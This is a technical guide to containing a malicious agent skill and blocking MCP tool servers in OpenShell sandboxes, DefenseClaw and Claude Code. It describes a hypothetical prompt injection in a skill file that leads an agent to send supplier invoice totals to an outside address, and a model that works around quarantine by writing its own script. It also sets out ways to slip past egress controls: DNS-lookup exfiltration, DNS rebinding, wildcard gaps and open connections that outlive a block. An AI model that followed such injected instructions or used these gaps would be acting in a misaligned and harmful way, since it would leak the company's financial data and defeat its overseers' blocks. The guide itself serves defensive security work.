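The sandbox's own restrictions are hard to change once the agent is running. NVIDIA's *Policy Schema Reference* divides settings into static ones, which OpenShell fixes when it creates the sandbox, and dynamic ones, which an administrator can update later. The filter on system calls (a program's requests to the kernel) is static, according to NVIDIA's *OpenShell Security Best Practices*.

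| Control | What it limits | Can it change while the sandbox runs? |
|---|---|---|
| File rules | Folders that processes can read or write | No |
| System-call filter | Requests that processes can make to the kernel | No |
| User and group | The account under which the agent runs | No |
| Network rules | Destinations, and which programs may reach them | Yes |

To change a static setting, the administrator has to destroy the sandbox and create a new one. The administrator can change network rules without recreating the sandbox because a separate program enforces them on each new connection.

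OpenShell enforces its file rules with Landlock, a Linux kernel security feature that lets a process restrict its own access to files. Its child processes inherit the restrictions. A process can later add restrictions to itself but can't remove existing ones, so a malicious skill can't loosen the rules. The security team also can't use Landlock to tighten the rules on extract.py while it runs, because Landlock doesn't let an administrator impose new restrictions on a process from outside.

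Under OpenShell's default setting, "best_effort", a sandbox logs a warning and starts without the file rules if the kernel lacks Landlock or if it can open none of the permitted paths. If only some of the paths are missing, it skips those and applies the rest. Under the stricter "hard_requirement" setting, the sandbox does not start in any of these cases. After a warning about invoice-helper, the team should read the sandbox's startup log before assuming that the script had access only to the permitted folders.

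Ordinary file permissions are more flexible because an administrator can change them from outside the sandbox at any time. In NemoClaw, NVIDIA leaves the folder containing OpenClaw's configuration and skills writable by default so that the agent can install skills itself. The agent could therefore write invoice-helper back into the folder after the team has quarantined the skill. NVIDIA provides commands that lock the folder from outside while the sandbox is running. The lock also stops the agent from installing or updating legitimate skills, so a team might keep it only until the incident is over.

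Linux checks whether a process may use a file when the process opens it. After that, the process can normally keep reading through that open connection, even if somebody changes the file's permissions, moves it or deletes it. If extract.py has already opened a spreadsheet of supplier accounts, quarantining invoice-helper will not close the spreadsheet.

Deleting extract.py from the disk during quarantine also does not stop a copy that is already running, because Python reads a script into memory before running it. The script might fail later if it tries to load another file from the missing folder, but a single-file script does not need to.

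The team therefore has to end the process. It can search for commands that mention the invoice-helper folder and kill those processes, which Linux does not let them block. This search will miss a helper program that the script started under another name, and that program can keep running after the script ends. Because every skill uses the same account, the account name will not show which skill started it. The program does stay inside the sandbox, with the same restrictions as the script.

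Stopping the entire sandbox is more reliable. DefenseClaw has a command that stops or restarts the sandbox's services, which should end the script, its helper programs and the agent together. But on a server that runs OpenClaw for many users, this could interrupt people who have never used invoice-helper. The team has to decide whether the risk of missing a process justifies that interruption. It probably does if the script is suspected of stealing account details. A skill that has no script and only gives outdated tax advice leaves no process to find.

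The order of these steps also matters. If the team kills extract.py before quarantining its files, the agent may see that the command failed and run it again. Quarantining the files first makes a second attempt fail.

### What stays in the conversation

Ending the script does not remove the skill's instructions from the model's context, which is all the text the model receives with a request. The client added the text of SKILL.md to the conversation when the model opened the file, and it normally resends that conversation with every request. The instructions therefore stay in the context even after the file is gone.

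Suppose SKILL.md tells the agent to send each invoice total to an outside address "for validation". The security team quarantines the skill, and the agent's next attempt to run extract.py fails. The model's context still contains the user's request to finish the batch and the skill's instructions. The model may write a replacement script, extract the totals itself and send them to the address. None of these steps requires invoice-helper to be installed.

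DefenseClaw has further opportunities to notice this because it inspects both the text that OpenClaw sends to the model and the agent's tool calls. Cisco's *OpenClaw integration* describes how the plugin passes each request to the background service before it reaches the model. In action mode, the service can refuse a request that contains a recognised attack, but it may not recognise an instruction to send totals for validation, which can look like normal business. Cisco describes no step that searches a conversation for the text of a blocked skill and removes it.

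The list of available skills can also be out of date. OpenClaw records the eligible skills when a session starts and normally reuses that list until the session ends. If change watching is on, OpenClaw can refresh the list during a session, and the agent sees the new list on its next turn. In a February 2026 version, though, changes to the skills folder apparently did not reach the prompts of existing sessions, even though the code for detecting them was present. An existing session would keep listing invoice-helper until it ended or OpenClaw compacted it.

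Compacting replaces a long conversation with a shorter summary so that it fits within the model's limit. OpenClaw rebuilds the system prompt at that point, which can remove invoice-helper from the list of skills. But the summary may still contain an instruction from the skill, such as "Continue sending totals to the validation address", after the full text of SKILL.md is gone.

An administrator could tell the agent to ignore everything from invoice-helper. This control is advisory, since the model still receives the old instructions along with the new one and may follow either. To remove the old instructions, the team has to end the session and start another without the previous conversation or a summary of it.

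It should start the new session only after disabling and quarantining invoice-helper, or the new session may list the skill again. The accounts department then has to work out which invoices the old session had finished, because the new session will not have a record of this.

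## How is a tool server cut off from the network?

After the old session is closed and invoice-helper is quarantined, the security team still has two tool servers to block. The remote one, at mcp.example.com, runs on someone else's machine, so the team can't quarantine its files or kill its process and can only stop the agent from connecting to it.

The agent client could refuse to contact the server, as Claude Code does when a serverUrl entry blocks it, but this affects only connections the client makes. The script extract.py could still read the access token from a configuration file and call mcp.example.com directly. A rule at the edge of the sandbox applies to connections from the client, its scripts and anything they start.

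### The path of one connection

A program in an OpenShell sandbox has no direct route to the internet. The sandbox has its own network namespace, a Linux feature that gives a group of processes separate network interfaces and routes, and the only way out leads to OpenShell's egress proxy. According to NVIDIA's *How OpenShell Works*, the proxy checks each connection with a policy engine, a program that compares requests with the written rules. A call from OpenClaw to mcp.example.com goes through five steps:

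1. OpenClaw sends the proxy a request to connect to mcp.example.com on port 443, the usual port for encrypted web traffic.
2. OpenShell identifies the executable file that made the request.
3. The proxy sends the host, the port and the program to the policy engine.
4. The policy engine looks for an entry that lists both the destination and the program.
5. If there is one, the proxy connects to the server and relays the traffic. If not, it refuses the connection.

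NVIDIA's *Customize Sandbox Policies* requires a connection's destination and program to match the same policy entry. If one entry lets Node.js, the program that runs OpenClaw, reach mcp.example.com and another lets Git reach github.com, Node.js still cannot reach github.com. Within a single entry, every program can reach every destination, so an entry with three programs and four hosts permits twelve combinations.

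The agent can send requests to its language model through a separate address, inference.local, which these rules do not cover. Even if the team removed every destination from the network policy, the model could keep working and use any tools that don't need the network.

NVIDIA appears to have moved these checks out of the sandbox during 2026. In May, the supervisor, the OpenShell program that starts the agent and enforces the policy, ran inside each sandbox. In a later description from NVIDIA, the supervisor runs outside, because anything inside the sandbox shares it with an untrusted agent. The part that remains inside reports what the agent is trying to do, and the supervisor decides whether to allow it.

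### Removing the server from the policy

This entry lets OpenClaw reach the department's remote server:

```yaml
network_policies:
  accounts_server:
    endpoints:
      - host: mcp.example.com
        port: 443
    binaries:
      - path: /usr/bin/node
```

To block the server, the team removes its endpoint, which is the host and port:

```
openshell policy update accounts --remove-endpoint mcp.example.com:443 --wait
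```

Here "accounts" is the sandbox's name, and "--wait" keeps the command running until the sandbox reports that it has loaded the new policy. The team doesn't need to add a deny entry, because OpenShell refuses any destination that no entry covers.

The next time OpenClaw tries to connect to mcp.example.com, the policy engine finds no matching entry and the proxy refuses the connection. In an example from NVIDIA, the refused program receives HTTP error 403 from the proxy. The model may then retry with curl or a Python script, but those attempts also fail because no program has an entry for this host any more. The sandbox log records the host, port, program and reason for each refusal, so the team can see whether anything is still trying to connect.

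The command can also succeed but leave the server reachable. It removes only the port given in the command, so a server that listens on port 8443 as well stays reachable there if the policy lists that port. Another entry may cover the same host with a wildcard, such as `*.example.com`. OpenShell can add entries for services whose credentials it manages, and these do not appear in the policy file the team wrote. The command `openshell policy get accounts --full` prints the policy the sandbox enforces, including these additions, so the team can check there for any entry that still covers the server.

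Other sandboxes keep their own policies. An administrator can set a global policy for all sandboxes, but it replaces each sandbox's policy in full, so it has to list every destination that any agent in the company still needs. While a global policy is in force, OpenShell rejects updates to individual sandboxes, including the command above.

### Connections that are already open

Removing an entry from an allow list affects the next check, but an open connection may never be checked again. A firewall often decides whether to allow a connection when it starts, then applies that decision to later packets. Linux tracks these connections in a table called conntrack. A simple proxy has the same weakness because, once it allows a connection, it copies data in both directions until one side closes it.

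Even though MCP is stateless, a tool call could still get through after the endpoint is removed, because a client can send many separate requests over one network connection, a practice called HTTP keep-alive. If OpenClaw opened a connection at 9:00 and the team removed the endpoint at 10:00, a tool call at 10:05 could travel over the old connection without a new check.

OpenShell uses hot reload to replace the rules of a running sandbox without restarting it. It ties each connection to a policy generation, the version of the rules in force when the connection opened. When an administrator changes the rules, the supervisor publishes a new generation and closes connections from the old one. Most clients reconnect automatically, and OpenShell then checks the new connection against the current policy.

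In April 2026, NVIDIA's *Customize Sandbox Policies* described hot reload but did not mention open connections. The May version said that HTTP connections the proxy could read would be closed, but it excluded what it called raw streams. NVIDIA had removed that exclusion by September.

| Connection open when the rules change | May 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| HTTP keep-alive, inspected by the proxy | Closes before the next request | Closes |
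| Encrypted traffic with inspection switched off | Stays open | Closes |
| Traffic that is not HTTP | Stays open | Closes |
| WebSocket, a two-way channel that starts as an HTTP request | Stays open | Closes |
| Event stream, a long response that arrives in pieces | Stays open | Closes |

The May exclusions mattered for tool servers because MCP allows a server to answer over an event stream. If mcp.example.com was streaming a response when the team removed its endpoint, OpenClaw's next request would have failed, but the server could have kept sending text into the model's context until the stream ended.

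The September behaviour also affects servers that the team did not block, because hot reload closes connections from the previous generation even when the new policy still permits their destinations. Suppose the agent has sent a payment instruction to the bank, and the team removes mcp.example.com before the bank confirms the payment. The connection to the bank closes, so the agent receives no confirmation even if the payment went through. If it repeats the instruction, the department may pay a supplier twice. The agent can safely reconnect and repeat a request that only reads data, but the team should check recent payments before letting it retry any of them.

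Tensorlake, which runs sandboxes for agents, describes a similar method in *Updating egress policies on running sandboxes*. Its customers often want open internet access while a sandbox installs software, then access to only a short list of destinations once the agent starts work. Previously, they had to take a snapshot of the sandbox and restore it to change the rules. Tensorlake can now replace the rules while the sandbox is running, using a firewall on the machine that hosts it.

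The firewall writes the current policy generation into conntrack's record of each new connection. An update then takes these steps:

1. Tensorlake prepares and checks the complete new set of rules before it touches the live ones.
2. It saves the new policy as pending, so that it can recover if something interrupts the update.
3. It cancels the connections that its proxy is relaying under the old rules and prevents any check still in progress from opening another.
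4. It switches the firewall to the new rules in one operation. From then on, the firewall drops every packet from a connection with an older generation number.
5. It marks the new policy as current, and programs that reconnect have to satisfy it.

Without the third step, the proxy could start checking a connection under the old policy, finish after the policy changes and let the connection through. The firewall also drops packets that appear to continue a connection it has no record of, so a program cannot pass off an old connection as a new one.

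Tensorlake describes a mechanism that cuts all existing connections and makes the new decision when a program reconnects, much as OpenShell does, although Tensorlake introduces this as analysing existing connections again. Sparing the permitted connections would mean comparing each one with the new rules, and any mistake would leave a blocked server connected. Cutting everything is easier to get right, but it interrupts the payment.

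Both accounts are vendors' descriptions of their own products. A team can test the behaviour by opening a long-lasting connection to a harmless server, removing its endpoint and watching whether data still arrives. The team should also send data when it tries to reconnect, because in Tensorlake's system a connection to a forbidden host appears to open and fails only when the program sends something. This happens because the proxy has to accept the connection before it can read the host name.

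### Stopping a local server

The department's local server, ledger-server, does not communicate with OpenClaw over the network, so it has no endpoint to remove. The team has to end the server's process and prevent OpenClaw from restarting it.

As with the script in invoice-helper, the order matters. If the team kills the process first, OpenClaw may restart it from the configuration file. The team can first run `defenseclaw mcp unset`, which removes the server from OpenClaw's configuration, and then kill the process and any helper programs. If it cannot identify them all, it can stop the whole sandbox.

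Network rules limit what a local server can reach. If ledger-server fetches figures from an outside accounting service, its connection passes through the proxy, so blocking the service's endpoint stops the fetching. The server could still answer the agent's questions from files on disk, and could still change or delete those files. Blocking the npm registry would stop npx from downloading the package again, but not from running a copy it had already saved.

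Both ledger-server and OpenClaw run on Node.js, so an entry for one may also let the other through, as with Python scripts that share an interpreter.

A local program that relays requests to mcp.example.com gets past Claude Code's address entries, but sandbox rules block it. Inside an OpenShell sandbox, the relay needs the same entry for mcp.example.com that OpenClaw needed, and the team has removed that entry. A relay on an outside host that the policy permits would still work, because the proxy would detect only a connection to that host.

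### What a list of hosts cannot separate

Several tool servers can share one host. A hosting company might run the department's invoice server at tools.example.net/invoices and its calendar at tools.example.net/calendar. A rule that contains only the host and port treats these as one destination, so the team must either cut off both or leave both connected. Similarly, one server can offer several tools, so cutting off mcp.example.com removes its harmless search function along with the function that leaks data.

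Data can also leak through a permitted host. If the policy lets an agent write to github.com for its own work, a malicious script might use that access to upload supplier accounts to a stranger's repository. A rule that checks only the host and port would allow both uploads, because they go to the same place.

Wildcards can also leave a blocked server reachable. NVIDIA's OpenShell accepts a wildcard only in the first part of a host name, as in `*.example.com`, and rejects `*` alone or `*.com`. But `*.example.com` still allows every server that the owner of example.com sets up, now or later. If the accounts policy contains this wildcard, mcp.example.com stays reachable even after its separate entry is removed. OpenShell's deny rules apply to particular requests within an endpoint, so the simplest solution is to replace the wildcard with the names of the hosts that staff need. Tensorlake's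 policies have a deny list for hosts that overrides the allow list, so its customers could keep the wildcard and exclude one server.

A wildcard's meaning can also change. In May 2026, NVIDIA documented `*` in a web path as matching one segment, the text between two slashes. By September, `*` could match slashes as well. According to the May documentation, the allow rule `/repos/*/issues` would match `/repos/acme/issues` but not `/repos/acme/project/issues`. It now matches both, so an administrator who wrote such a rule in the spring should recheck it.

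Network packets carry a numerical address, not a host name, and a service can change its addresses at any time. If a firewall looked up mcp.example.com once and blocked the address it found, the server's owner could restore access by moving to a new one. Because many host names can share one address, a rule that permits an address can also admit unrelated sites.

Tensorlake describes an attack that exploits the delay between a lookup and a connection. An attacker makes a host name alternate between a permitted address and a forbidden one, such as the cloud provider's metadata service, which can give credentials to programs on the machine. The firewall looks up the name and gets the permitted address. The program then looks it up again, gets the forbidden address and connects to it. Tensorlake prevents this by having its proxy look up the name, check the address and connect to that same address.

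Some programs, such as database clients, cannot use a web proxy. When one of them looks up a host name, OpenShell returns a substitute address. When the program connects to that address, OpenShell recovers the host name, checks the current policy and connects only to a real address that it has already checked. A program that skips the lookup and uses the server's real address gets no access this way.

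Looking up a host name can itself leak data. To find an address under example.com, the lookup system sends the full name to servers that the domain's owner controls. A script could look up "de89370400440532013000.example.com", where the first part is a supplier's bank account number. The lookup fails because no such host exists, but the owner of example.com can read the number in the server's log. An account number fits in one lookup because each part of a host name can hold up to 63 characters, but a large file would take many lookups.

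In OpenShell, this channel opens when the policy has a wildcard for direct TCP connections, such as those database clients need, because the wildcard also allows lookups of every matching name. NVIDIA recommends exact host names for these connections. OpenShell logs failed lookups of matching names, but only after the data has left. Tensorlake's design may have a similar leak for denied hosts. It refuses to give a program the address of a denied host, but its proxy may still look up the name privately to keep the firewall's deny list current. If that lookup reaches the denied domain's own servers, it carries any data the program encoded in the name.

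### Rules for single requests and tools

To separate two servers on one host, or two tools on one server, the proxy has to read the requests. OpenShell can apply rules at several levels of detail:

| Rule applies to | What it can separate | Must the proxy decrypt? |
|---|---|---|
| Host and port | mcp.example.com from other hosts | No |
| HTTP method | Reading from writing | Yes |
| Path | /invoices from /calendar | Yes |
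| MCP tool name | One tool from another on the same server | Yes, including the body of the request |

Suppose the warning concerned only one function of mcp.example.com, called send_summary, and the department still needs two others. The team could write:

```yaml
network_policies:
  accounts_server:
    endpoints:
      - host: mcp.example.com
        port: 443
        path: /mcp
        protocol: mcp
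        enforcement: enforce
        rules:
          - allow: { method: initialize }
          - allow: { method: notifications/initialized }
          - allow:
              method: tools/call
              tool:
                any: [read_invoice, list_invoices]
    binaries:
      - path: /usr/bin/node
```

The first two rules permit the messages that set up the exchange, and the third permits calls to two tools. OpenShell refuses a call to send_summary because no rule allows it. If a program bundles several calls into one request and any is forbidden, OpenShell refuses the whole bundle.

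The rule must use the word "enforce" to block forbidden requests. With "audit" instead, OpenShell logs these requests but lets them through, so the rule is only advisory. MCP rules take more work to change than host rules because the short update command does not support them. The team has to edit the policy file and replace the whole policy.

Mixing rule types on one host can undo a tool rule. OpenShell authorises a request if any matching endpoint allows it, so a general HTTP rule for mcp.example.com could permit a call to send_summary even though the MCP rule doesn't allow it. OpenShell now rejects updates that would create this overlap. It still accepts existing policies that contain the overlap so that unrelated updates work, but NVIDIA advises administrators to repair them.

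Even without an overlap, tool rules leave much of the exchange unchecked. OpenShell cannot restrict a tool's arguments, so a call to read_invoice could carry a supplier's bank details in a search field. It also does not check MCP messages coming back from the server, so a response with hidden instructions reaches the model. And if the server's owner moves the harmful code from send_summary to read_invoice, calls to read_invoice still match the rule.

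These rules depend on decryption because TLS, the standard encryption for web traffic, hides everything in a request except, usually, the host name. OpenShell's proxy therefore presents its own certificate to the program in the sandbox, decrypts and checks the request, then opens a second encrypted connection to the real server. Programs accept the proxy's certificate because OpenShell adds its own certificate authority to those that the sandbox trusts.

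Tensorlake's proxy reads the host name from the unencrypted start of the connection instead of decrypting the traffic. Tensorlake says it chose this because decryption breaks programs that accept only a particular certificate, requires a certificate authority that the company would have to protect, and would let the company read its customers' traffic. Tensorlake can therefore block mcp.example.com as a whole, but not an individual tool on it. If the host name is also encrypted, the connection counts as having no name, and a policy with an allow list drops it unless an entry permits its IP address.

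OpenShell users can turn off decryption for programs that do not tolerate it, but only host rules then apply to those connections. When OpenShell supplies the password for a service, it requires an inspected connection by default.

A company that trusts the proxy with its data can use rules for single requests to set much narrower blocks. Biometric Update's *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents* reports an NVIDIA test in which agents tried to gain write access to a protected GitHub repository. Over twelve sessions totaling nine hours, an AI reviewer made 416 decisions and wrongly approved one proposal that included write access. OpenShell rejected the resulting policy before it became active, and the agents never wrote to the repository.

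The result is encouraging, but the wrongly approved proposal was malformed, so it does not show that OpenShell would have stopped a correctly written policy with the same permission. OpenShell would normally allow a write if the policy granted write access, so the strictness of the rules depends on the person or program that approves changes to them.

### What DefenseClaw's server block changes

With DefenseClaw, the team would normally block the remote server through Cisco's command and leave OpenShell's policy to the software:

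```
defenseclaw mcp block https://mcp.example.com/mcp --reason "security warning"
```

At DefenseClaw's launch, Cisco claimed that blocking a server removes it from the sandbox's list of permitted destinations. Cisco's FAQ gives a general description of the mechanism, in which DefenseClaw writes OpenShell's policy file and triggers a reload. Cisco's command reference, *defenseclaw mcp*, describes blocking a server by name or address but does not mention the network policy. None of these sources explains which entries DefenseClaw deletes when a wildcard covers the server or when an approved server shares its host.

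The command can also block local servers. Cisco's example blocks one called "local-tools", which OpenClaw starts with npx. A local server has no address to delete, and the reference does not mention ending its process, so after blocking ledger-server, the team should check whether it is still running.

The unblock command reverses a block by taking the server off the block list and clearing DefenseClaw's enforcement records. The server then goes through a normal scan at the next check. The allow command puts the server on the allow list, which exempts it from the scan. Cisco does not specify whether either command restores a deleted endpoint, so an approved server could remain unreachable until somebody adds its address again.

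Whether DefenseClaw can change network access during a session depends on how OpenClaw runs:

| Setup | Does OpenShell filter the network? | Can a block change network access live? |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox mode on Linux | Yes | Yes, according to Cisco, through a policy reload |
| Host mode on Linux | No | No |
| macOS or Windows | No | No |

In host mode, a script with the access token can still connect to mcp.example.com directly. The company could block the host in its office firewall, but this would protect an employee's laptop only while its traffic goes through the office network.

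In sandbox mode, the result also depends on the OpenShell version. When Cisco made its launch claim in March 2026, NVIDIA had not yet documented what happens to open connections, and in May NVIDIA still excluded event streams and WebSockets. A team using a version from that spring should restart the sandbox after blocking a server, because a reload alone may leave the server connected.

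## How quickly does a block take effect, and what happens if the new rules do not arrive?

When an administrator removes mcp.example.com from a policy, nothing changes for the agent until the new policy reaches the sandbox. Until then, the agent can keep calling the server. The delay has six steps:

1. The security team decides to block the server.
2. An administrator publishes the new rule where clients or sandboxes look for rules.
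3. Each client or sandbox fetches the rule.
4. The software validates the rule, which means checking that it can read and apply it.
5. The software activates the rule for new connections and, in some systems, for open ones.
6. The software confirms to the administrator that the rule is in force.

The decision to block can take far longer than the other steps. Some ClawHavoc packages, for example, were still on ClawHub four days after Koi's first count. Delivering new rules quickly helps little if nobody acts on a warning until the next morning. But an agent works quickly, so it can also do a lot of damage after the team has made its decision if it is slow to fetch the new rules.

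### Three documented timings

| System | How a running agent gets new rules | Documented time |
|---|---|---|
| DefenseClaw | The block command changes the agent's setup and OpenShell's network policy | Under two seconds |
| OpenShell | The supervisor gets them from a central service | Varies; a command can wait until the sandbox has loaded them |
| Claude Code, with settings from Anthropic's servers | The client asks for them at startup and then every hour | Up to an hour |

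Cisco gives the two-second figure in its DefenseClaw launch post. The two seconds seem to start with the block command, so they exclude the time spent deciding to block. The post describes no test, and outsiders could not run one at the time because Cisco had not yet released the code.

OpenShell keeps its policies in a central service called the gateway, which is separate from DefenseClaw's gateway. According to NVIDIA, a full policy replacement with the `--wait` option exits with code 0 if the policy loaded, 1 if validation failed and 124 if it timed out. After a 124, the team has to check the sandbox itself to find out which rules are in force.

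An organisation can put Claude Code's managed settings on each machine with device-management software, in which case the delay depends partly on that software. It can also enter them in the claude.ai console, and each client then fetches them from Anthropic at startup and every hour during a session. Claude Code applies most changes to a running session without a restart.

A user can check whether the new rules reached one machine by running `claude doctor`, which reports whether the latest fetch succeeded and, if not, whether saved rules still apply. For a whole company, the team can use OpenTelemetry, a standard way for programs to export logs and measurements. Claude Code can include tool server names in these logs, so the team can search for calls to mcp.example.com after the block. The team has to set this up before an incident, because changes to the export settings don't affect a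 running session until the next launch.

### The arithmetic of polling

Suppose a client polls for new rules at a fixed interval, T. A newly published block has to wait for the next poll, which can take anywhere from almost no time to T. The average wait is T/2 if the block is equally likely to be published at any moment. Validating and activating the new rules takes additional time.

The next table shows the effect on an agent that makes one tool call every five seconds. Claude Code uses the hourly interval, and the others are for comparison.

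| Polling interval | Average wait | Calls in that time | Longest wait | Calls in that time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 5 seconds | 1 | 10 seconds | 2 |
| 30 seconds | 15 seconds | 3 | 30 seconds | 6 |
| 5 minutes | 2.5 minutes | 30 | 5 minutes | 60 |
| 1 hour | 30 minutes | 360 | 1 hour | 720 |

Only some of the 360 calls would go to the blocked server, mcp.example.com. If one in ten did, it would receive 36 more requests after the team had decided to cut it off. Each could contain a supplier's account details.

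A company with many agents has to wait for the last one to get the new rules. If 100 sessions poll at evenly spread times, 75 of them still have the old rules 15 minutes after the block, and the last one gets the new rules after almost an hour. The 100 agents make about 36,000 calls in total before they have all received the block.

The average can also be misleading when people start work together. Suppose everyone in the accounts department opens Claude Code between 9:00 and 9:10, and each session counts its hour from when it started. A block published at 9:11 reaches the first person at 10:00 and the last at 10:10. Everyone waits at least 49 minutes, although the average wait for a block published at a random time is 30 minutes.

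Staff can shorten the wait by restarting Claude Code, which triggers a fetch, but one restart may not be enough. If the machine has rules saved from an earlier session, Claude Code normally applies those first and fetches new ones in the background, so it could connect to mcp.example.com before the block arrives. Claude Code saves the new rules after a successful fetch, and a second restart then begins with the block in place.

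### Can Cisco's two seconds hold?

Cisco's claim covers several actions that take effect in different ways.

| Part of the block | Could it finish in two seconds without a restart? |
|---|---|
| Moving a skill's files to quarantine | Yes, for an ordinary folder |
| Telling OpenClaw to disable a skill | Yes, if DefenseClaw's background service is running |
| Removing a remote server from the network policy | Depends on how OpenShell receives the change |
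| Tightening a sandbox's file or process limits | No |
| Cutting network access in host mode | No, because OpenShell does not filter the network there |

The broadest reading of the claim is wrong, because the file and process limits stay fixed until an administrator creates a new sandbox, according to NVIDIA's *OpenShell Security Best Practices for Controls, Risks, and Configuration Guidance*.

NVIDIA says the sandbox's supervisor keeps a live session open to the gateway, and that policy updates are among the things sent over it. If the gateway sends each network policy change immediately, two seconds is plausible. But NVIDIA also says running sandboxes poll for their settings. If network policies arrive through a similar poll, the polling interval limits how quickly a change can take effect.

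With a ten-second polling interval, only about one block in five would arrive within two seconds, even if every other step took no time. With a 30-second interval, about one in 15 would. To guarantee that every block arrives within two seconds, OpenShell would have to poll more often than every two seconds.

A team can measure how quickly a block takes effect in its own installation. It can run a script in the sandbox that sends a request to a harmless server ten times a second, block the server, and note the time of the last request that succeeds. It should repeat the test at least 20 times, at irregular intervals, because a single block may come just before a poll.

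### What happens to a session that is already running

In Claude Code, the effect of a new rule on a running session depends on who added the server. An organisation can provide remote servers to all its users through the `managedMcpServers` setting. If an administrator removes one, Anthropic says that a running interactive session disconnects from it after reading the changed settings. A non-interactive run, which users start with `claude -p` to complete a task without further input, keeps the server until the run ends. If the accounts department starts an overnight batch this way at 18:00 and an administrator removes the server at 18:05, the batch can use it all night.

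Anthropic does not say whether Claude Code closes a working connection to a server when the team adds that server to the block list. Claude Code checks the list before it loads a server, and again when a user reconnects the server or turns it back on. A user who tries to reconnect to a newly blocked server gets an error that mentions the organisation's policy.

Anthropic says a server disappears from the server list without a warning once a policy blocks it. This might mean that Claude Code also disconnects the server, but it could equally describe the list a user sees in the next session. The team should assume the agent can keep using a blocked server until the session ends, unless its own test shows otherwise.

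The safest response therefore depends on where the server came from and how the agent is running:

| Server | Interactive session | Non-interactive run |
|---|---|---|
| Provided by the organisation | Remove it from managedMcpServers, and add a block entry so that a user cannot add it again | Also end the run |
| Added by a user | Add a block entry and end the session | Add a block entry and end the run |

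Ending a session interrupts the work, some of which may be hard to resume. A team with an egress proxy can avoid this by blocking a remote server at the proxy and leaving the session open.

An organisation can also deploy a file called managed-mcp.json, which fixes the set of servers that Claude Code may load. If an administrator replaces it with an empty list, the servers that users had added stop loading the next time those users start a session. This is therefore not a quick way to block servers in sessions that are already running.

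### When a mistake or a dialog holds up the block

A rule can reach the right place and still have no effect, because the software rejects it or waits for somebody to approve it.

If an administrator makes several policy changes in one command, OpenShell applies either all of them or none. Suppose the team replaces the accounts policy with one that removes mcp.example.com and also lets a database client make direct TCP connections. If the sandbox started without support for those connections, OpenShell rejects the entire update and keeps the old policy, so the agent can still reach mcp.example.com.

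Claude Code applies the valid parts of an update and drops the rest, although for some settings it falls back to a stricter value. The claude.ai console warns administrators about entries it considers invalid but still lets them save those entries. Claude Code could therefore drop a mistyped block entry while applying everything else in the update. If none of the settings can be applied as written, Claude Code normally keeps the previous rules.

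Anthropic also requires users to approve some settings before an interactive session applies them. These include hooks, which run commands on the user's machine, and settings that weaken the sandbox. Suppose an administrator adds the block on mcp.example.com and a new hook at the same time. The user sees a dialog about the hook, and Claude Code applies neither the hook nor the block until the user approves. If the user refuses, Claude Code exits. If a session cannot show the dialog, it keeps the last settings the user approved, which do not include the block.

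The team can avoid these problems by publishing an urgent block in a separate update. An update with only one change is also easier to check and reverse.

### What Claude Code does without new rules

Software that cannot fetch or read its rules can fail closed, which means refusing everything, or fail open, which means carrying on without the rules. Many systems instead keep the last rules they received, which preserves old blocks but misses new ones.

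The risk of using old rules depends on the type of list. With an old block list, a newly discovered malicious server still runs. An old allow list still stops a server that nobody had approved, but it doesn't stop one whose approval the team has just withdrawn.

Claude Code's behaviour at startup depends on whether it has saved rules and whether the organisation has turned on a setting called forceRemoteSettingsRefresh:

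| At startup | By default | With forceRemoteSettingsRefresh |
|---|---|---|
| The fetch works and there are saved rules | Starts with the saved rules and updates them in the background | Waits for the new rules |
| The fetch works and there are no saved rules | May start before the rules arrive | Waits for the new rules |
| The fetch fails and there are saved rules | Starts with the saved rules | Exits |
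| The fetch fails and there are no saved rules | Starts without the organisation's server-delivered rules | Exits |

On a first launch, Claude Code waits up to five seconds for the rules if the user signs in as it starts. If the rules take longer, or if the user had already signed in, it opens the session while still fetching them. An agent could connect to a forbidden server before they arrive. If the fetch fails, Claude Code warns the user in an interactive session that no remote policy applies. Any managed settings already on the machine still apply.

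These defaults have exceptions. For users with a Team or Enterprise login, Anthropic can require Claude Code to have the organisation's settings before a session starts. Claude Code then does not start if it has neither the current settings nor a recent saved copy. Clients that sign in through a company's own gateway for Claude apps also wait for the rules, and normally exit if they cannot reach the gateway.

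Claude Code applies stricter rules to servers that the organisation provides than to the block and allow lists. It does not connect to these servers from a saved copy of the settings until Anthropic's servers have confirmed the settings. If no confirmation comes within 30 seconds, the session starts without those servers. Suppose the team removes mcp.example.com from managedMcpServers while an employee's laptop is switched off. If the laptop starts the next day but cannot fetch its settings, Claude Code will not connect to the server. If the employee had added the server personally, the laptop would have only the old block list, and the server could load.

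If an organisation turns on forceRemoteSettingsRefresh, staff cannot start Claude Code when they cannot reach Anthropic's servers. They can still use the sign-in commands, so an expired login does not lock them out. Claude Code saves this setting with the others and enforces it at later launches. To enforce it at the first launch, the organisation has to put the setting on the machine beforehand, because Claude Code has not yet received any settings from Anthropic.

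The setting controls only startup. If an hourly poll fails during a session, the session keeps its current rules. Each failed poll adds another hour to the wait, so the one-hour maximum applies only while polls succeed. An agent that starts at 9:00 and loses contact with Anthropic's settings service at 9:30 could still be using the 9:00 rules at the end of the day.

Some sessions never receive the rules. For example, an automated job may use an API key from the Claude Console, which belongs to a separate organisation from the company's claude.ai account. Claude Code gives the job the settings of the organisation that owns the key, so a block that the team publishes in claude.ai does not reach it. The team has to give the job a login from the right organisation or put the settings on the machine that runs it.

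### What OpenShell does without valid rules

OpenShell handles missing rules differently from invalid ones. If the supervisor cannot refresh its configuration, it keeps the last version that worked, according to NVIDIA. The agent can keep working through a short outage, but a new block has no effect until the supervisor reconnects.

If the rules arrive but are invalid, the result depends on where OpenShell finds the problem. The gateway checks most changes before it saves or sends them. NVIDIA says that if the gateway rejects a change, the active policy stays in force, whatever failure mode the administrator has chosen to protect the sandbox from a bad policy. An administrator who makes a mistake while blocking mcp.example.com therefore gets an error message, and the server stays reachable.

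A bad policy can sometimes get past the gateway, for example when two changes happen at once or when a sandbox is starting. The supervisor checks the policy again and responds in one of two modes:

- In "fail_closed" mode, the default, it refuses all new outgoing connections and closes those that began under the previous rules. The sandbox leaves this quarantine when it receives a valid policy.
- In "retain_last_valid" mode, it keeps enforcing the previous valid policy. If there is no previous policy, it refuses connections, as in the default mode.

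The administrator sets the mode for the entire gateway, and an individual sandbox cannot override it. OpenShell logs which policy it rejected, why, and whether the previous one is still active.

The default may not apply to older installations. NVIDIA's April 2026 guide, an earlier edition of the same page, describes neither mode. NVIDIA told administrators there to fix and resend any policy with the status "failed", but did not say which rules the sandbox would enforce in the meantime. A team still using a version from that spring should test whether the default applies before relying on it.

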